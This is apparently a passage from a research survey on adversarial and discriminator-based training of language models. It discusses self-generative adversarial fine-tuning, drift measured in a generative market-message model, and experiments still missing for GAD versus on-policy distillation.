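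Discriminators do better on correctness in some other settings. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RARO, a method that learns from example solutions without a checker. On Countdown, the ordinary version of the number task, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with a checker. One model both solves problems and criticizes solutions, according to *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026). A critic that can work through the arithmetic is much more likely to find an error than Damani and colleagues' discriminator, which reads an answer and outputs a probability. Sums are also easy to check, so the result may not carry over to subjects where the critic knows no more than the writer.

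Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, likewise used one model for both roles. The model sees four training examples and writes a new one, consisting of a question and its solution. It then answers whether a given example is "Real" or "Fake", and its score is

$$D(z)=\frac{P(\text{Real}\mid z)}{P(\text{Real}\mid z)+P(\text{Fake}\mid z)}$$

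After adversarial fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.7 percent on GSM8K's school word problems, compared with 68.6 percent after maximum-likelihood training and 68.0 percent before any fine-tuning. Each figure has a margin of about 1.2 points. One round took an hour and a half on four A100 GPUs.

Here too, the model quickly became better at spotting generated examples than at producing ones that passed as real. After one round, it gave real examples an average score above 0.9 and its own below 0.2. The method still worked because it compares generated examples with one another, and their scores still differed. Another problem is that real examples can be wrong. One human-written solution in the training data takes "half an hour" to mean 20 minutes and gets the wrong answer. Before adversarial training, the model gave this solution almost no chance of being real, and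 the training teaches it to raise that score.

### Drift in a stream of market messages

None of these experiments measured whether the models' text gets worse as it gets longer. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) measured this for stock-market messages rather than text. Their model has 78.5 million parameters and learned by maximum likelihood to predict orders and cancellations for Google's shares, each encoded as a 26-token message. Given 500 real messages, the model generates the next 500, and a copy of the exchange's matching program carries out the orders.

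To measure drift, they took 4,096 stretches of unseen data and compared the real continuations with the model's. At each position, they counted how often each token occurred in the real continuations and in the generated ones, then computed the KL divergence between the two distributions. Arora and colleagues had to use another language model as a stand-in for human writers, whereas here the comparison was with real data. The divergence was 3.1 times as large over the last 25 messages as over the first 25. It stayed flat when they compared real data with real data.

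They then trained a critic to tell real streams from generated ones and used its scores to adjust the model. Because the exchange program has no derivative, they tried small random changes to the parameters and moved toward those that scored well. These are the results for the divergence added between the first messages and the last:

| Further training | Added divergence, relative to the original model |
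|---|---|
| Adversarial training (average of ten runs) | −26% |
| More maximum-likelihood training, with the computation of a full adversarial experiment | +3.9% (not significant) |
| Random parameter changes, with the best version selected | +27% |

This is direct evidence that drift can occur, that additional likelihood training does not always reduce it, and that adversarial training can. The adversarial training took 12 processor-hours per run, compared with 170 for pretraining, and raised the model's loss on real prefixes by 0.1 percent. SeqGAN's adversarial training had damaged its model's predictions far more.

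The improvement is smaller than it appears from the headline figure. After 500 messages, the trained model's total divergence was 11.3 percent lower than the original model's. Together with the trained model's growth factor of 2.3, this implies that it started roughly 20 percent further from the real data, so part of the slower growth comes from a worse start. The effect was stronger in a version trained with GRPO, which began 75 percent worse than the original model and ended only 1 percent better.

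Growing divergence is also weaker evidence of error accumulation than it seems, because a model's output can drift even when its error at each step stays constant. Suppose the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, so half of all days are rainy. A model overestimates the chance of rain by 2 percentage points after every day, wet or dry. It generates rain on the first day 52 percent of the time, but over time its share of rainy days climbs to 60 percent. Bismuth and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish this from a model that predicts worse after its own mistakes, and adversarial training could have helped simply by removing a constant bias.

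The decoder may also have contributed, because it sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens. Maximum-likelihood training fits the full distribution and cannot correct for this truncation, whereas the critic scores the text the decoder produces.

The model could also exploit the critic, even though the critic kept training. Realism improved for 15 to 20 steps and then declined. By step 50, one of three trial runs was 25 percent worse than the original model on a standard set of market statistics. Bismuth and colleagues therefore used those statistics, not the critic's scores, to decide when to stop training. The chosen versions improved on these statistics by 17.6 percent on average, but the gap between buying and selling prices became 34 percent less realistic. The critic's input included the messages but not the list of standing orders that determines this gap.

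The study is best read as showing that such an effect is possible in language. Its model is tiny by the standards of language models, and a larger one that fits its data more closely might drift much less. Comparing the 400th message across thousands of streams makes sense because a market produces similar messages all day, but the 400th words of thousands of essays have little in common. The statistics also do not measure whether a text keeps to its subject and argument.

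### Comparisons still missing

The most obvious missing experiment is a fair comparison of GAD with on-policy distillation that uses the teacher's probabilities. Chi and colleagues could not run one with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. They also tried an open Qwen teacher, but their Llama students divide text into different tokens than Qwen does, so the models' probabilities cannot be compared directly. Hong and colleagues ran the probability-based method, which reached 47.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, but they used a different teacher for GAD.

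A suitable experiment would train a student on the same prompts by plain imitation, by GAD and by on-policy distillation, using a teacher with the same vocabulary. This would show how much performance is lost when a discriminator estimates what the teacher's probabilities provide directly. The answer may depend on the task, because probabilities are not always the best signal. Hong and colleagues' own method, which used only text, reached 63.3 percent with an open Qwen teacher. The teacher compares its answers with the student's, writes a list of criteria, and then marks each of the student's answers against the list.

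A second comparison would keep the discriminator and change only the prefixes, for example by having the student complete openings taken from the teacher's answers. Chi and colleagues cite reduced exposure bias as a reason for on-policy training, but their experiments changed the prefixes and the judge together. Neither they nor Damani and colleagues tested whether adversarial training had made their models better at recovering from errors inserted into an answer.
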